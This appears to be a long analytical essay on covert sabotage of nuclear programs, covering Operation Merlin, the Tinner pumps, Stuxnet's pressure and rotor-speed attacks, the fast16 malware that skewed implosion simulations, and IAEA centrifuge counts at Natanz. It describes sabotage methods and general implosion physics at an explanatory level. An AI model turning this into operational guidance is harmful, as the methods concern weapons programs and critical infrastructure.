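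The story therefore rests on one man's memoir, written more than 20 years later, and it probably didn't happen as he tells it. Matt Bivens, a former editor of The Moscow Times, argued in the newspaper's *Farewell Dossier* that such a blast would have met the definition of an act of war and that Moscow could have responded in kind. He was right about the danger, but the case is too doubtful to cite as evidence that sabotage on this scale can go unanswered.

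### Operation Merlin

The best-documented use of a false design is a CIA operation that became evidence in a criminal trial. In January 2015 a jury in Virginia convicted Jeffrey Sterling, a former CIA officer, of leaking the operation to the journalist James Risen, who had described it in a book. To prove the leak, prosecutors had to show the jury CIA cables and call CIA officers to testify.

In Operation Merlin, the CIA planned to give Iran flawed drawings of a Russian "fireset", a bomb's firing circuit. A cable that Consortium News cites shows that the agency's new Counter-Proliferation Division had devised the scheme by March 1996. Experts at a US national laboratory would prepare the drawings with flaws so serious that nobody could make the fireset work. Iran would then waste time, money and people on it, according to the summary of the cables in Consortium News' *CIA Found No Magic in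 Operation Merlin* (2015). The package also included a list of very specific parts. According to Digital Journal, the CIA hoped to recognize these parts if Iranian buyers went looking for them, which could reveal something about Iran's program even if its engineers never built the device.

The courier was a Russian émigré engineer whom the CIA called Merlin. AP's *CIA asset 'Merlin' testifies about mission at CIA leak trial* reported that he told the jury about his trip to Vienna in early 2000, where he had trouble finding the Iranians' address. He left the drawings at Iran's mission to the International Atomic Energy Agency. According to Dawn's *Book reveals botched plot*, Risen's book says that he opened the packet against orders and added his own note, which exposed the scheme. His handlers had told him that Iran already had the technology and that the aim was to learn how much it knew.

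A false design must contain much that is true to be convincing. Digital Journal describes the Merlin drawings as a working Russian design that the CIA had altered and left incomplete. An engineer who can compare the drawings with another source can find the false parts and use the true ones. Iran probably had such a source in Khan, whose network sold centrifuge technology and, in Libya's case, a bomb design. Risen argued that Merlin may therefore have sped up Iran's program. CIA witnesses seem to have known the risk. World Beyond War, a campaign group hostile to the operation, reported that one officer called a fireset part of the "crown jewels" of a weapons program, and that witnesses accepted that the drawings might amount to real help, which US export law would forbid.

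The cables and testimony prove that the CIA planned the operation and that the drawings were delivered, but they do not show what Iranian engineers did with them. It therefore remains unproven whether the flaws wasted the engineers' time, as the CIA hoped, or the drawings saved them time, as Risen feared. Outside observers could not tell the two outcomes apart.

The trial also revealed a problem that the planners do not seem to have considered. Once a government has planted one false nuclear drawing, Iran can claim that any other incriminating drawing was planted too. Inspectors at the International Atomic Energy Agency were investigating Iran's past weapons work partly with documents from foreign intelligence services. emptywheel's *What Was the CIA Really Doing with Merlin by 2003?* (2015) quotes a Bloomberg report in which two diplomats said the inspectors would probably review that intelligence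 because of the doctored blueprints.

### The Tinners and the vacuum pumps

Friedrich Tinner, a Swiss engineer and vacuum expert, began working with Khan in the mid-1970s. Centrifuge rotors spin in a near vacuum to avoid drag and heating from air, so an enrichment plant needs many good pumps. Space War's *CIA used Swiss to thwart foreign nuclear programs*, summarizing a 2008 New York Times investigation, reports that the CIA recruited Tinner's son Urs in 2000 and Urs later brought in his father and his brother Marco. In 2003 and 2004, international inspectors found vacuum pumps in Iran and Libya that looked perfect but did not work properly. They traced the pumps from the German maker, Pfeiffer, to the Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico.

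Many accounts combine these facts and say the Tinners delivered the sabotaged pumps. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Eli Lake's New Report and the Inadvertent Conflation of Sources* says the Institute does not know whether they did. It cites the German magazine Focus, which reported in 2005 that seven Pfeiffer pumps sold to US national laboratories in 2000 had ended up in Iran and Libya. One reached Natanz through a trading company in Dubai. The Institute adds that others have often exaggerated the family's role, and that the Tinners encouraged this because it helped them avoid prosecution. *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case*, by Albright and Rietz, says the family turned on the Khan network in 2003, three years after the date in the newspaper's account. If the later date is right, the pumps sold in 2000 probably traveled some other way.

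Court records confirm only part of this account. A Swiss federal ruling confirmed in 2010 that the brothers had worked for the CIA, according to Arms Control Wonk (2010). Jordans and Keaten report in *Court finds 3 Swiss guilty of aiding nuclear ring* that all three men pleaded guilty in September 2012 to helping Libya's weapons program, and that the court accepted their cooperation with the CIA as a mitigating circumstance. DW (2012) gives the sentences as 50 months for Urs, 41 months for Marco and a suspended two years for their father. The sons had already served their time in custody. The evidence about the pumps is weaker because it comes from journalists' reports of what inspectors found.

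The better evidence may no longer exist. The Arms Control Association reported that in 2007 the Swiss government destroyed key files and canceled an inquiry into the family's CIA links, although Swiss law forbids such work for a foreign intelligence service. Former Bush administration officials told the New York Times that the purpose of destroying the files was less to thwart terrorists than to hide the family's relationship with the CIA, according to Physics Today's *Swiss nuclear proliferation smuggling case had CIA link* (2008). The Institute concludes that clumsy American intervention brought out far more detail than a quiet guilty plea would have, and tipped off Iran about the sabotaged equipment.

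An agent inside a smuggling network has to keep delivering goods that work, or the network's customers will go elsewhere. A Swiss court convicted the Tinners for real help to Libya, and no public record shows how much of what they supplied worked.

### Power supplies and missile parts

Gholam Reza Aghazadeh, then head of Iran's atomic energy organization, told an Iranian newspaper in 2007 that 50 newly installed centrifuges had exploded in one night at Natanz the year before. He blamed the units that regulated their electricity, which Iran had imported through Turkey and which he said someone had "manipulated". Centrifuges need a steady current to hold their speed, so a bad power supply could well have this effect. The failure is easy to believe because a named official admitted to an embarrassing loss. His explanation deserves more caution, because sabotage would be less embarrassing for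 Iran than incompetence and no government has admitted responsibility. By his account, Iran afterwards checked imported instruments before using them.

In February 2019 the New York Times reported that the United States had for years slipped faulty parts and materials into the supply chain for Iran's missiles and space rockets. According to its sources, unnamed current and former officials, the program began under President George W. Bush and was revived by the Trump administration. The Times noted that 67% of Iran's attempts to reach orbit over 11 years had failed, compared with about 5% worldwide. That gap doesn't show how much the sabotage contributed, because Iran had made few attempts and new space programs often lose their first rockets. The right comparison would be with other new programs working under sanctions. Whether or not the story was accurate, it may have made Iranian engineers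 distrust imported parts. In August 2023 Iran's government said it had foiled an Israeli plot to supply its missile makers with defective connectors, and Chinese officials have since voiced similar suspicions about imported AI chips.

### Hezbollah's pagers

On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, exploded almost simultaneously. Hezbollah walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The two attacks killed several dozen people, including two children, and wounded about 3,000. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu acknowledged Israel's responsibility that November, a rare open admission of supply-chain sabotage.

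Hezbollah turned to pagers because it feared that Israel could track mobile phones. Israeli agents used front companies to sell it pagers under a Taiwanese brand, with a thin layer of explosive inside each battery. The pagers worked normally and, according to later press reports, passed Hezbollah's scanners.

Israel's pager attack targeted people rather than a weapons program, and Israel did not use it to avoid war. According to press reports, Israel triggered the pagers when it did because it feared that Hezbollah was about to discover the explosives inside. Within two weeks, Israel had killed Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, and sent troops into Lebanon. The risk that an enemy will find a hidden weapon puts pressure on its owner to use it early, which makes escalation more likely.

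### North Korea, and the value of isolation

In May 2015 Reuters reported that the United States had tried to attack North Korea's nuclear program with a worm related to Stuxnet, at about the time Stuxnet was breaking centrifuges in Iran. The developers had written code that would activate on infected machines with Korean-language settings, but it never reached the computers that ran the weapons program. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with the campaign, and no document has confirmed it, though officials have less reason to invent a failure than a success.

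Malicious code needs a way into the target's computers. Iran's contractors carried laptops and memory sticks between the outside world and its plants, and its engineers used the internet. North Korea had very few internet connections, controlled its citizens' travel and communications, and let hardly any foreigners near its sensitive sites. But Khan's network served North Korea as well as Iran and Libya, so a doctored pump might have got through where the code did not.

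Doing without foreign technology would be ruinously expensive for most states, and the greater that expense, the more an attacker gains when the victim finds a doctored part. Weiss was confident in 1982 because Soviet computing was more than a decade behind the West's, and if the Soviet Union rejected stolen technology, it would have had to rely on its own. Iran had easier choices in 2006. It could test what it imported, which took time but gave it better controls, or learn to make the parts itself, which would deny its enemies the chance to tamper with imports.

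## What the recovered code of fast16 and Stuxnet was built to do

Sabotage software survives better than sabotaged hardware because it spreads as exact copies, while a government can lock away a faulty pump. Anyone who finds a copy can reverse-engineer it, that is, take it apart to see how it works. Analysts have studied Stuxnet, the Natanz worm, this way since 2010. In April 2026, the security firm SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026) revealed an older program that corrupted calculations of the kind bomb designers run.

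Reverse engineering can show what equipment or software a program looks for, what it changes there and under what conditions. Analysts can use this to estimate how much its makers knew about the target and how much work they put in. The code does not record who ordered it, and it rarely shows whether the program did any harm. Langner called the outcome at Natanz unclear because nobody had published how many of the plant's controllers, the small industrial computers that run valves or motors, Stuxnet had reached. He added that the trouble at Natanz in 2009 could in theory have had another cause.

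Even the target can be hard to identify from code alone. Falliere, O Murchu and Chien (2011) analyzed the worm for the security firm Symantec in *W32 Stuxnet Dossier*, but their summary still described the target as a facility "such as a gas pipeline or power plant". Identifying Natanz required knowledge of enrichment. By Langner's account, the code fits cascades of 164 centrifuges in 15 stages, which is how Iran arranged its machines until 2012.

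### How researchers found fast16

SentinelOne's researchers were looking for the earliest malware built around Lua, a small scripting language that several later state-made hacking tools used. In 2019 one of them, Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, found a file that somebody had uploaded two years earlier to VirusTotal, a public service that scans suspicious files. Almost no antivirus product flagged it. A line of text inside the file mentioned a component called "fast16", a name that had already appeared in a leak.

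In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published tools stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA). One tool contained a list of names of drivers, low-level software that runs deep inside an operating system. American hackers used the list to recognize other states' tools, or friendly ones, on a computer they had broken into, and to decide whether to back off. The entry for fast16 read "Nothing to see here – carry on". According to the journalist Kim Zetter's report *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, published in Zetter Zero Day, Guerrero-Saade and his colleague Vitaly Kamluk failed for years to work out what the code did, then made progress with the help of AI.

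The timestamps in the files run from June to August 2005. Programmers can forge timestamps, but these look genuine because the driver cannot run on Windows 7, which came out in 2009, or anything later, and the code checks for security products of the early 2000s.

Fast16 has two main parts. One copies the malware to other computers, avoiding any that has one of 18 security products. Symantec's *Fast16*, a second analysis published in May 2026, found that the makers had confined this spread to the victim's own network. The other is the driver, which alters certain calculation programs as the computer loads them.

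Spreading to other computers helps maintain the deception, because an engineer who distrusts a result will usually run the calculation again on another machine. If that machine is clean, the deception fails. Guerrero-Saade told NPR's Nick Fountain that a second machine would give "the right wrong answer" and that "the idea was to drive these people nuts" (Fountain 2026, *Researchers find malware that may have aimed to slow down Iran's nuclear program*).

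SentinelOne could not say at first what the calculations were about. It found that the code's search patterns matched three engineering programs from the period, which were used for work such as crash testing, structural analysis and modeling water flow. Days later, Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine*, by an independent analyst, described a deliberately false response curve. The malware left a number unchanged up to a certain level, then lowered it along a straight line, and finally held it at a fixed low value. The settings included 60, 48 and 19, but the analyst could not tell what they measured. He guessed that the malware made some material look stronger than it was, so that a finished part would fail early, and he doubted that anyone would ever identify the process.

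Symantec identified it within weeks and confirmed that the malware targeted LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, two commercial programs that simulate violent physical events such as car crashes and explosions. Symantec's account gives 60 and 48 as densities in grams per cubic centimeter. The 19 is probably the ordinary density of uranium metal, but gold and tungsten have nearly the same density, so that number alone would not have identified the material.

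### What fast16 did to a bomb simulation

In an implosion bomb, the explosives must compress the core until it is supercritical, meaning that a chain reaction grows. Engineers who cannot test a real device can simulate the compression and track the pressure and density inside the core over time.

Fast16 interfered only with runs of this kind. It checked whether the user had chosen one of the mathematical models of high explosives and whether the run had reached a certain stage, then waited until the simulated material passed 30 grams per cubic centimeter. According to Symantec, uranium reaches that density only under the shock of an implosion. An engineer simulating a car crash or checking the software against a textbook problem would have got correct answers, and so had good reason to trust the program.

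Past that point the malware lowered the reported stress, which here means roughly the pressure inside the metal. In LS-DYNA the reduction began at a density of 30 and grew in a straight line, so the program would report about 90% of the true stress at 33, about half at 45 and 1% at 60. In a simulation that peaked at 33, the curve would sag slightly near the top, and an engineer would probably blame a weak design or a slightly wrong figure for the metal's properties.

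David Albright, the physicist who founded the Institute for Science and International Security, told Zetter that engineers would probably not notice anything odd about values that were 1 to 5% too low. On the LS-DYNA line, errors of that size occur only at densities between about 30.3 and 31.5. A simulation that compressed the metal further would have shown larger errors, which a careful team might question. Symantec also found a cruder routine that abruptly cut some values to a tenth, a change that would be hard to mistake for a real physical effect.

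It is less clear what the engineers would have concluded. Zetter Zero Day reports that fast16 made good designs look like failures, because the pressure seemed too low to make the core supercritical. The engineers would then have added explosive or changed their equations to fix a problem that did not exist. But when Symantec ran a tampered simulation, the metal compressed more than it should have. Pressure resists compression, so a program that understates it lets the simulated core shrink further. Engineers watching density might have thought their design was working better than it was.

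The same run could show both effects, with suspiciously low pressure and suspiciously high density. Symantec says the results may have shown a false success, a false failure or plain anomalies. It says an expert might have noticed the inconsistencies, but how the users reacted remains unclear. If engineers had built a bomb based on a false success, it might have failed. Albright doubts that the errors would have got that far. He expects that the engineers kept getting bad results, argued about them and lost time and morale.

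### What the ten software versions imply

The malware needs a separate set of search patterns for each version, or build, of the software it tampers with. Symantec sorted the 101 patterns into nine or ten groups, each for a different build of LS-DYNA or AUTODYN. The attackers seem to have added the group for one older build after the group for a newer one. Vikram Thakur of Symantec suggests that the engineers blamed the software for their strange results and went back to an earlier version, and that the attackers found out and targeted that version too. If so, somebody was regularly giving the attackers information from inside the program.

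The differences between versions of AUTODYN give this some support. Symantec's figures show that the malware used steeper slopes for some versions than for others. By those figures, at a density of 33 the reported pressure could be from 73 to 94% of the true value, depending on the version. Two computers running the same version would give the same wrong answer, but a team that changed versions would get a different one. That might well convince them that the software was at fault, though it would also be a clue that something was interfering with it.

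The argument assumes that the order of the list reflects the order in which the programmers wrote it. The attackers might also have bought every common version and prepared for all of them, or meant to target more than one group of engineers. Symantec adds that a few of the patterns may belong to other programs.

If Thakur is right, the operation began well before August 2005, the date on the recovered file, because the attackers had already followed the engineers through several versions by then. It may have started before the end of 2003, when Iran halted its weapons work, according to a 2007 US intelligence assessment.

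### Who was fast16's target?

Researchers agree that the malware was meant for a group designing an implosion weapon. The Institute's analysis, reprinted by Homeland Security News Wire as *Fast 16 Malware Aimed at Undermining Proliferant State Nuclear Weapons Programs*, describes the likely victim as a team calculating implosions of weapon-grade uranium and calls Iran "a credible target". The Institute, Symantec and Zetter worked on the problem together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be.

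Zetter's report is more definite than the Institute's, describing nuclear experts as certain that the target was Iran. In the same article, however, Albright says he cannot exclude North Korea or possibly Syria. He points to Iran because of the timing, the access the attackers needed and the focus on uranium. North Korea's bomb work in those years relied mainly on plutonium, which supports his last point.

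According to Albright, academic publications also show that both programs were used in Iran during those years. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran banned computer models of nuclear explosive devices, and the Institute for Science and International Security (2024) found a large number of recent Iranian studies that it thinks disregard the ban. Those later papers show that Iranian scientists were interested in such modeling, but they are weak evidence of who was running simulations in 2005.

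In the American view, Iran halted its weapons work in 2003, which would have left little reason to sabotage it afterward. Israeli and German intelligence maintained that Iran revived the work in 2005. Albright thinks it continued on a much smaller scale, largely on computers and without physical tests. That would have made the simulations more important to Iran and more attractive to a saboteur. He also notes that documents Israel obtained in 2018 show the program was already struggling with its design and short of scientific knowledge before 2003. Its engineers could therefore easily have mistaken the errors fast16 introduced for their own.

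### Stuxnet's attack on gas pressure

Iran's first working centrifuge, the IR-1, came from a European design of around 1970 that Khan had stolen. It broke often, but Iran could build the machines faster than they failed, so it accepted the losses and relied on a protection system to keep the rest running. When a centrifuge began to vibrate, valves cut it off from its neighbors. If too many machines in one stage were cut off, the gas pressure in that stage rose, and another valve released the excess.

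Stuxnet's earlier payload, the part of the malware that does the damage, attacked the plant through this system. Langner found that it took over the valve controllers, each of which could serve up to six cascades, or 984 centrifuges. At first it passed every signal through unchanged. When a rare combination of conditions occurred, it recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop, so the operators' screens and the automatic alarms showed nothing wrong. Meanwhile it closed valves so that gas could flow into the cascades but not out, and kept the relief valves shut. This raised the pressure and the strain on the rotors.

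The attackers closely monitored the pressure and the state of the centrifuges, and stopped the attack before the gas became dense enough to solidify. Solid uranium compound would have wrecked hundreds of centrifuges at once, and Iran's engineers would have found the cause fairly easily from the wreckage. Langner concludes, in large part from this early stop, that the attackers wanted rotors to wear out and break early, perhaps weeks after an attack, so that the failures would look like more of the trouble Iran already had with the IR-1.

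Langner's evidence is good on the first point, because anyone can read the code that ends the attack. The motive is harder to prove, since the attackers may have been unsure how much pressure the machines could take and set the limit low to avoid being caught. Langner also thinks the attack was so complicated that a small change in the plant could have made it useless, and he does not know whether it ever worked.

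### Stuxnet's attack on rotor speed

A new version appeared in 2009 and attacked a different set of controllers, the ones that set the speed of the motors. About once a month it changed the speed of a whole cascade. In one attack it ran the rotors about a third faster than normal for 15 minutes. The strain on a rotor's wall rises with the square of its speed, so this raised the strain by about 80%. In the next attack it slowed the rotors almost to a standstill and brought them back up to speed. A rotor vibrates violently at certain speeds below its normal one, and each pass through them can break it.

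Langner doubts that the faster spin was meant to destroy the cascade outright, because the code then waited a month before running a different attack on the same machines. The attackers also left the protection system alone, though they already had code that could have disabled it. That system would have isolated broken centrifuges one by one, limiting the damage.

According to Langner, Stuxnet replayed recorded readings only during the pressure attack, although popular accounts often say it also did so while changing the rotor speeds. During the speed attack, the malware suspended the plant's control program, so screens that took their figures from the controller kept showing the last stored values. Rotor speed is supposed to stay constant, so a frozen number looked normal. An experienced engineer could still have noticed that the control program had stopped for almost an hour, and Langner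 thinks staff in the hall could have heard 164 machines slowing down if they had taken off their ear protection.

Langner argues that repeated, unexplained breakages would set Iran back about as much as destroying all its running centrifuges at once, and would also make its engineers doubt that they understood their own plant. By his count, Iran was running about 4,000 centrifuges in the summer of 2010 and had another 5,000 in storage. He compares this with Pakistan, where an earthquake destroyed some 4,000 centrifuges in 1981 without stopping the program. He also suggests that the makers of the 2009 version no longer cared as much about staying hidden. This is somewhat at odds with the idea that they wanted the damage to pass for bad luck, and different people, with different priorities, may have written the two versions.

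### Getting into an isolated plant, and out again

The controllers at Natanz had no direct connection to the internet, so somebody had to carry the code in. According to Langner, the early version could not spread by itself in the usual way, and an engineer had to open an infected project file, which could arrive on a memory stick or a laptop. Zetter reports that a Dutch mole installed Stuxnet on machines in Iran in the fall of 2007. If that is right, the attackers at first relied on one person's access.

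The later version could spread on its own, through local networks and memory sticks, using flaws in Windows that Microsoft had not yet fixed. Langner infers that the attackers had lost their direct route, or that they needed to reach equipment that other firms installed. The attackers aimed at the plant's contractors, who had much weaker security and did not know what they were carrying.

The worm's own records fit this. Each copy of Stuxnet kept a history of the computers it had passed through. Falliere and colleagues used these histories to trace 12,000 infections to five organizations, all with a presence in Iran. The attackers had infected the five a total of ten times between June 2009 and May 2010. In one case, a version reached a first victim's computer only 12 hours after the programmers finished it. Clocks can be wrong, as the dossier warns, but an interval that short suggests the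 attackers had very good access to at least one of the five organizations.

Contractors also carried the worm out of Natanz, according to Langner, when they connected their laptops to other clients' networks, some of which had remote links to offices abroad. He rejects the usual story that a programming mistake let Stuxnet escape onto the internet, because an infected controller held no code that could infect a laptop. A Belarusian antivirus company reported the worm in June 2010, and by the end of September Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60% of them in Iran. Somebody had submitted a sample of the earlier version to VirusTotal in 2007, but nobody understood what it was until they could compare it with the later one.

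By then the attackers could not have stopped Stuxnet. The malware on the controllers had no off switch, and in August 2010 Iran cut the connection that infected computers used to report back. Langner remarks that the attackers could have ended the operation only by phoning Tehran. Offering to call off the worm as part of a bargain would have required them to admit that it was theirs.

### Spoiling knowledge and wearing out machines

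Fast16 and Stuxnet used similar deceptions on different parts of the same task. Stuxnet hid the fact that machines were failing, while fast16 made calculations that may have been sound look wrong. Both worked in small steps and gave engineers reason to blame themselves. Zetter thinks both were meant to allow more time for negotiations with Iran.

Stuxnet did physical damage. Broken rotors stayed broken after engineers found the worm, and Iran had to use its stock of spares. Outsiders could also look for the effect, because international inspectors regularly counted the centrifuges at Natanz. Fast16 corrupted simulation results, so it left inspectors nothing to count, and its effect lasted only as long as engineers believed those results. Once they found the malware, they could repeat the simulations on clean computers, though they might not know which design decisions had relied on the bad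 results.

Fast16 was harder to catch, however, because a simulation has no broken parts to examine. The engineers could have checked its results on a computer that had never touched their network, with a program the malware did not recognize, or by experiment. An experiment would have been the most reliable check but also the most dangerous for Iran, since a test with real explosives might have exposed the work to inspectors. Any expensive computation whose result is hard to check independently, such as training a large AI model, has the same weakness.

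Stuxnet probably had more chance than fast16 of delaying an actual bomb. Iran was known to be enriching uranium when Stuxnet arrived in 2007. In 2005 it had no weapon-grade uranium and was only starting to resume enrichment after a suspension agreed with European governments. Losing a year on the weapon's design would have delayed a bomb only if the design was still unfinished when the uranium was ready. Fast16 might still have been worth the effort to an attacker who expected enrichment to go faster than it did, or who hoped that disappointing results would persuade Iran's leaders to give up.

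### Who wrote them

No government has acknowledged either program, but Stuxnet's code greatly narrows the list of possible makers. Falliere and colleagues estimated that five to ten core programmers worked on it for about six months, not counting managers and testers. Many states could manage that, but far fewer could have tested it. Langner argues that both of Stuxnet's attacks behave differently on empty centrifuges, so the makers must have had a working cascade of IR-1 machines filled with real uranium gas. The United States had acquired centrifuges of the same family from Libya in 2004.

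The case for American and Israeli authorship also rests on officials' accounts. In June 2012 the New York Times reporter David Sanger described the operation in detail. Langner estimates that five to ten high-ranking officials had talked to Sanger, and remarks that they seemed eager to take credit. Zetter, who wrote a book about Stuxnet, names the United States and Israel as its makers without qualification. She reports that a sabotage test took place in the United States in early 2006, and that President Bush authorized the operation after seeing the results. The officials' accounts agree with what the code required, and very few specialists now doubt them. The code contains much less evidence of how the two countries divided the work.

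The evidence on fast16 is thinner. The best piece is the entry in the NSA's list of drivers, in which the agency told American hackers to ignore the malware if they found it. We would expect this if the malware belonged to the NSA or a friendly service, and Zetter reads it that way. The entry also shows that the NSA knew the name, so fast16 had probably left the laboratory. But it does not identify the malware's maker, and the Americans might have had other reasons for the instruction.

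The required expertise supports the same conclusion. Whoever wrote fast16 knew how uranium behaves in an implosion, and knew two simulation programs well enough to alter them in memory without crashing them. LS-DYNA began in the 1970s at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, where the United States designs nuclear weapons, but it had been sold commercially since the 1980s, so its origin proves little. SentinelOne adds that some habits in the code are typical of programmers trained on the kind of older systems common in government and military work, which is suggestive at best.

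The cryptographer Bruce Schneier judged in *Fast16 Malware* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that the malware was almost certainly the work of a state and "probably US in origin", which seems a fair reading. Fountain reported in June 2026 that the CIA and the NSA had declined to comment and that the Israeli military had not replied. Nothing that has been published about fast16 points to Israel in particular, apart from Israel's part in Stuxnet and its long campaign against Iran's program.

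## What inspectors' figures show of the damage at Natanz

Stuxnet's code shows what its makers intended, but the best public evidence of its effect at Natanz comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that Iran does not divert nuclear material to secret uses. In those years the agency reported every few months how many centrifuges the plant held, how many were enriching uranium, and how much low-enriched uranium they had made. It did not report how many machines had broken or why any had stopped.

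### Three counts that can disagree

Iran planned the main hall at Natanz in units of 18 cascades, with 164 centrifuges in each cascade. Between 2008 and 2011 it had machines in three units, which the IAEA calls A24, A26 and A28. Workers install a cascade, pump the air out, and then feed in uranium hexafluoride gas. The IAEA counts the machines as installed at every stage, so the installed total can rise while the number enriching uranium falls. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) point out in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* that centrifuges under vacuum are usually spinning too, so they can break even when they are not enriching uranium.

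The output figures start as Iran's estimates. The IAEA compares them with readings from weighing equipment and takes a full inventory about once a year. Over short periods, the estimates and readings can differ a lot. Iran estimated that it made 257 kilograms between 23 November 2009 and 29 January 2010, but according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2010), only 159 kilograms had reached the storage cylinders. Much of the rest was probably still inside the plant. By 1 May, the IAEA had confirmed 581 of the 619 kilograms that Iran claimed to have made since November.

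An earlier gap was larger. World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on Iran, Syria* gives a running total of 630 kilograms in November 2008. Later totals, which Daily Alert's *The IAEA Report on Iran* quotes, imply 839 kilograms by the middle of that month. Anyone who compared the two would have seen a jump in production that happened only on paper. (All these weights are for uranium hexafluoride, of which about two-thirds is uranium.)

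### The figures from 2008 to 2011

The counts below come from the IAEA's reports and the Institute's summaries of them. Monthly output is an average over the months before each count.

| Count | Installed | Being fed gas | Output (kg a month) |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2008 | not given | about 3,800 | not given |
| June 2009 | at least 7,052 | 4,920 | about 78 |
| November 2009 | 8,692 | 3,936 | about 85 |
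| January 2010 | 8,610 | 3,772 | about 117 |
| May 2010 | 8,528 | 3,936 | about 120 |
| August 2010 | 8,856 | 3,772 | about 116 |
| November 2010 | 8,426 | 4,816 | about 133 |

The number of working centrifuges at Natanz began to fall well before the damage that made Stuxnet famous. In June 2009 Iran was feeding gas into 4,920 centrifuges, up from 3,936 in the previous report (Albright and Shire, 2009, *IAEA Report on Iran*). By 2 November the number was back to 3,936. Unit A24 was working normally, but in A26 Iran was feeding only six cascades, half as many as in June, and the IAEA (2009) found the other 12 under vacuum. At the end of January 2010 inspectors saw that Iran had disconnected "a number of centrifuges" in 11 of the cascades it was not feeding.

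Over the same months, the IAEA's count of installed machines fell by only 82 because it still included the disconnected cascades. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Supplement to Iran's Gas Centrifuge Program* counted only the 6,724 machines that were enriching or ready to enrich.

The well-known figure of 1,000 broken centrifuges appears in none of these counts. The 11 cascades together held 1,804 machines, and the IAEA did not say how many of those Iran had disconnected. But the figure fits what the agency's cameras recorded. Daily Alert's *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack* (2011), summarizing a Washington Post story, reports that Iran removed more than a tenth of the plant's machines and that hundreds of new ones then arrived. Inspectors also found that Iran had emptied one cascade in A28, the newest unit, and was emptying another.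 Iran may have wanted those machines as replacements, though the IAEA gave no reason.

### The Institute's case

IR-1 centrifuges break often, so the Institute first had to show that these losses were unusual. Officials close to the IAEA told the Institute that up to 10% could fail in a normal year. About 5,900 machines were enriching or under vacuum in November 2009, so Iran could have expected to lose up to about 300 in six months. It replaced more than three times that number in six months or less.

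Bad workmanship is the main rival explanation. Iran was already running its centrifuges below their rated speed to reduce breakage, and the machines in A26 may have been worse than those in A24. Albright and colleagues reply that poor parts would not explain why A26, where 12 cascades were enriching by June 2009, took so long to fail. They also cite Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organization, who said in November 2010 that a virus had reached the country's nuclear sites "one year and several months" earlier. That points to mid-2009, when the number of working machines began to fall. Salehi insisted that Iran had stopped the virus before it did any harm.

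The evidence is weakest on the plant's equipment. Stuxnet attacked only where it found enough frequency converters, the devices that set a motor's speed, from two particular makers. The Institute could not confirm that the plant used either make, and the IAEA did not know which converters Iran had installed. If A24 used different ones, that would explain why it kept running. Stuxnet may also have hit A24, and Iran may have replaced the broken machines too quickly for inspectors to notice.

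In February 2011 the Institute concluded that the attack had delayed the plant's expansion and used up scarce centrifuges. But Dawn quotes the Institute as writing that the attack did not stop the program "or even delay the continued buildup of LEU" (low-enriched uranium).

### Barzashka's case

Ivanka Barzashka based her claim that there was no setback on the same agency's data, mainly its physical inventories. Infosecurity Magazine quotes her calling these the most credible information available. The published totals allow a rough version of her comparison. The plant made about 80 kilograms a month between the inventories of November 2008 and November 2009. Between November 2009 and October 2010, when Iran replaced most or all of the broken machines, it made about 123 kilograms a month, an increase of about half.

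She also points out, in a passage Daily Dot quotes, that Iran went on installing new centrifuges between May and August 2009 while the number operating fell by more than 300. The IAEA's count of installed machines rose by about 1,100 in that time. Engineers who did not know what was breaking their centrifuges might well have gone on installing more, even though that would be odd for a plant in crisis.

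Barzashka and the Institute agree that Iran's uranium stock kept growing. They disagree about whether the worm broke the machines and how much the slower expansion mattered. Barzashka calls the evidence that the worm broke them "circumstantial and inconclusive". They also rely mainly on different measures, the Institute on working cascades and Barzashka on uranium.

Uranium output is a poor measure of how many centrifuges broke. Iran was feeding six cascades in A26 in both November and January, and it disconnected machines in 11 of the 12 cascades it was not feeding. The machines it removed had therefore almost certainly been idle already, and losing them did not reduce output that winter. Albright and Walrond (2011), in *Performance of the IR-1 Centrifuge at Natanz*, calculate that the average work done by each enriching machine rose by around half between the autumn of 2009 and the winter.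 They suggest that the machines still running had always been the better ones. A Western diplomat quoted by Israel National News also said that the Iranians seemed to be working hard to keep production steady. Barzashka is therefore right that uranium production suffered no setback, but this is weak evidence about whether Stuxnet worked against the centrifuges.

Her point about timing is stronger. Firstpost's *Stuxnet virus strengthened Iranian nuclear programme* quotes her argument that a cyberattack could have bought "valuable time" if Iran had begun producing weapons-grade material. But in 2009 Iran was making reactor-grade uranium and showed no sign of hurrying. A delay of a few months was therefore of little use to other governments, and Iran learned from the attack how vulnerable its plant was.

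She goes further, arguing that the worm may have benefited Iran overall because it exposed weaknesses that would otherwise have stayed hidden. Intelligence agencies disputed her findings, according to Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran's nuclear program* (2013). The benefit is hard to establish from inspectors' figures because they don't measure security. The plant also worked less efficiently in 2011 than in 2010. She would need to show that better protection later defeated an attack that would otherwise have succeeded.

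### How long a delay?

The simplest way to estimate the delay is to multiply the share of machines lost by the time it takes to replace them. If all 8,692 centrifuges had been enriching equally well, losing 1,000 would have cut the plant's capacity by 11.5%. Over six months of replacement work, the loss would add up to 6 × 0.115, or about 0.7 of a month of full output. The plant would remain about three weeks behind once the new machines were running.

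The plant was far from that ideal because it was using fewer than half of its machines. If all 1,000 machines had come from the 4,920 enriching in June 2009, the same calculation would give 1.2 months.

A third estimate uses the counts of working machines. If Iran had kept the 4,920 centrifuges of June 2009 running until November 2010, when the count had nearly returned to that level, it would have had about 14,000 more machine-months of enrichment (a machine-month is one centrifuge running for a month). That is nearly three months' work for a plant of that size. The estimate probably overstates the uranium lost, because the idle cascades seem to have been the worse ones. But it assumes that Iran would have added no working machines in those 17 months, so it underestimates lost growth.

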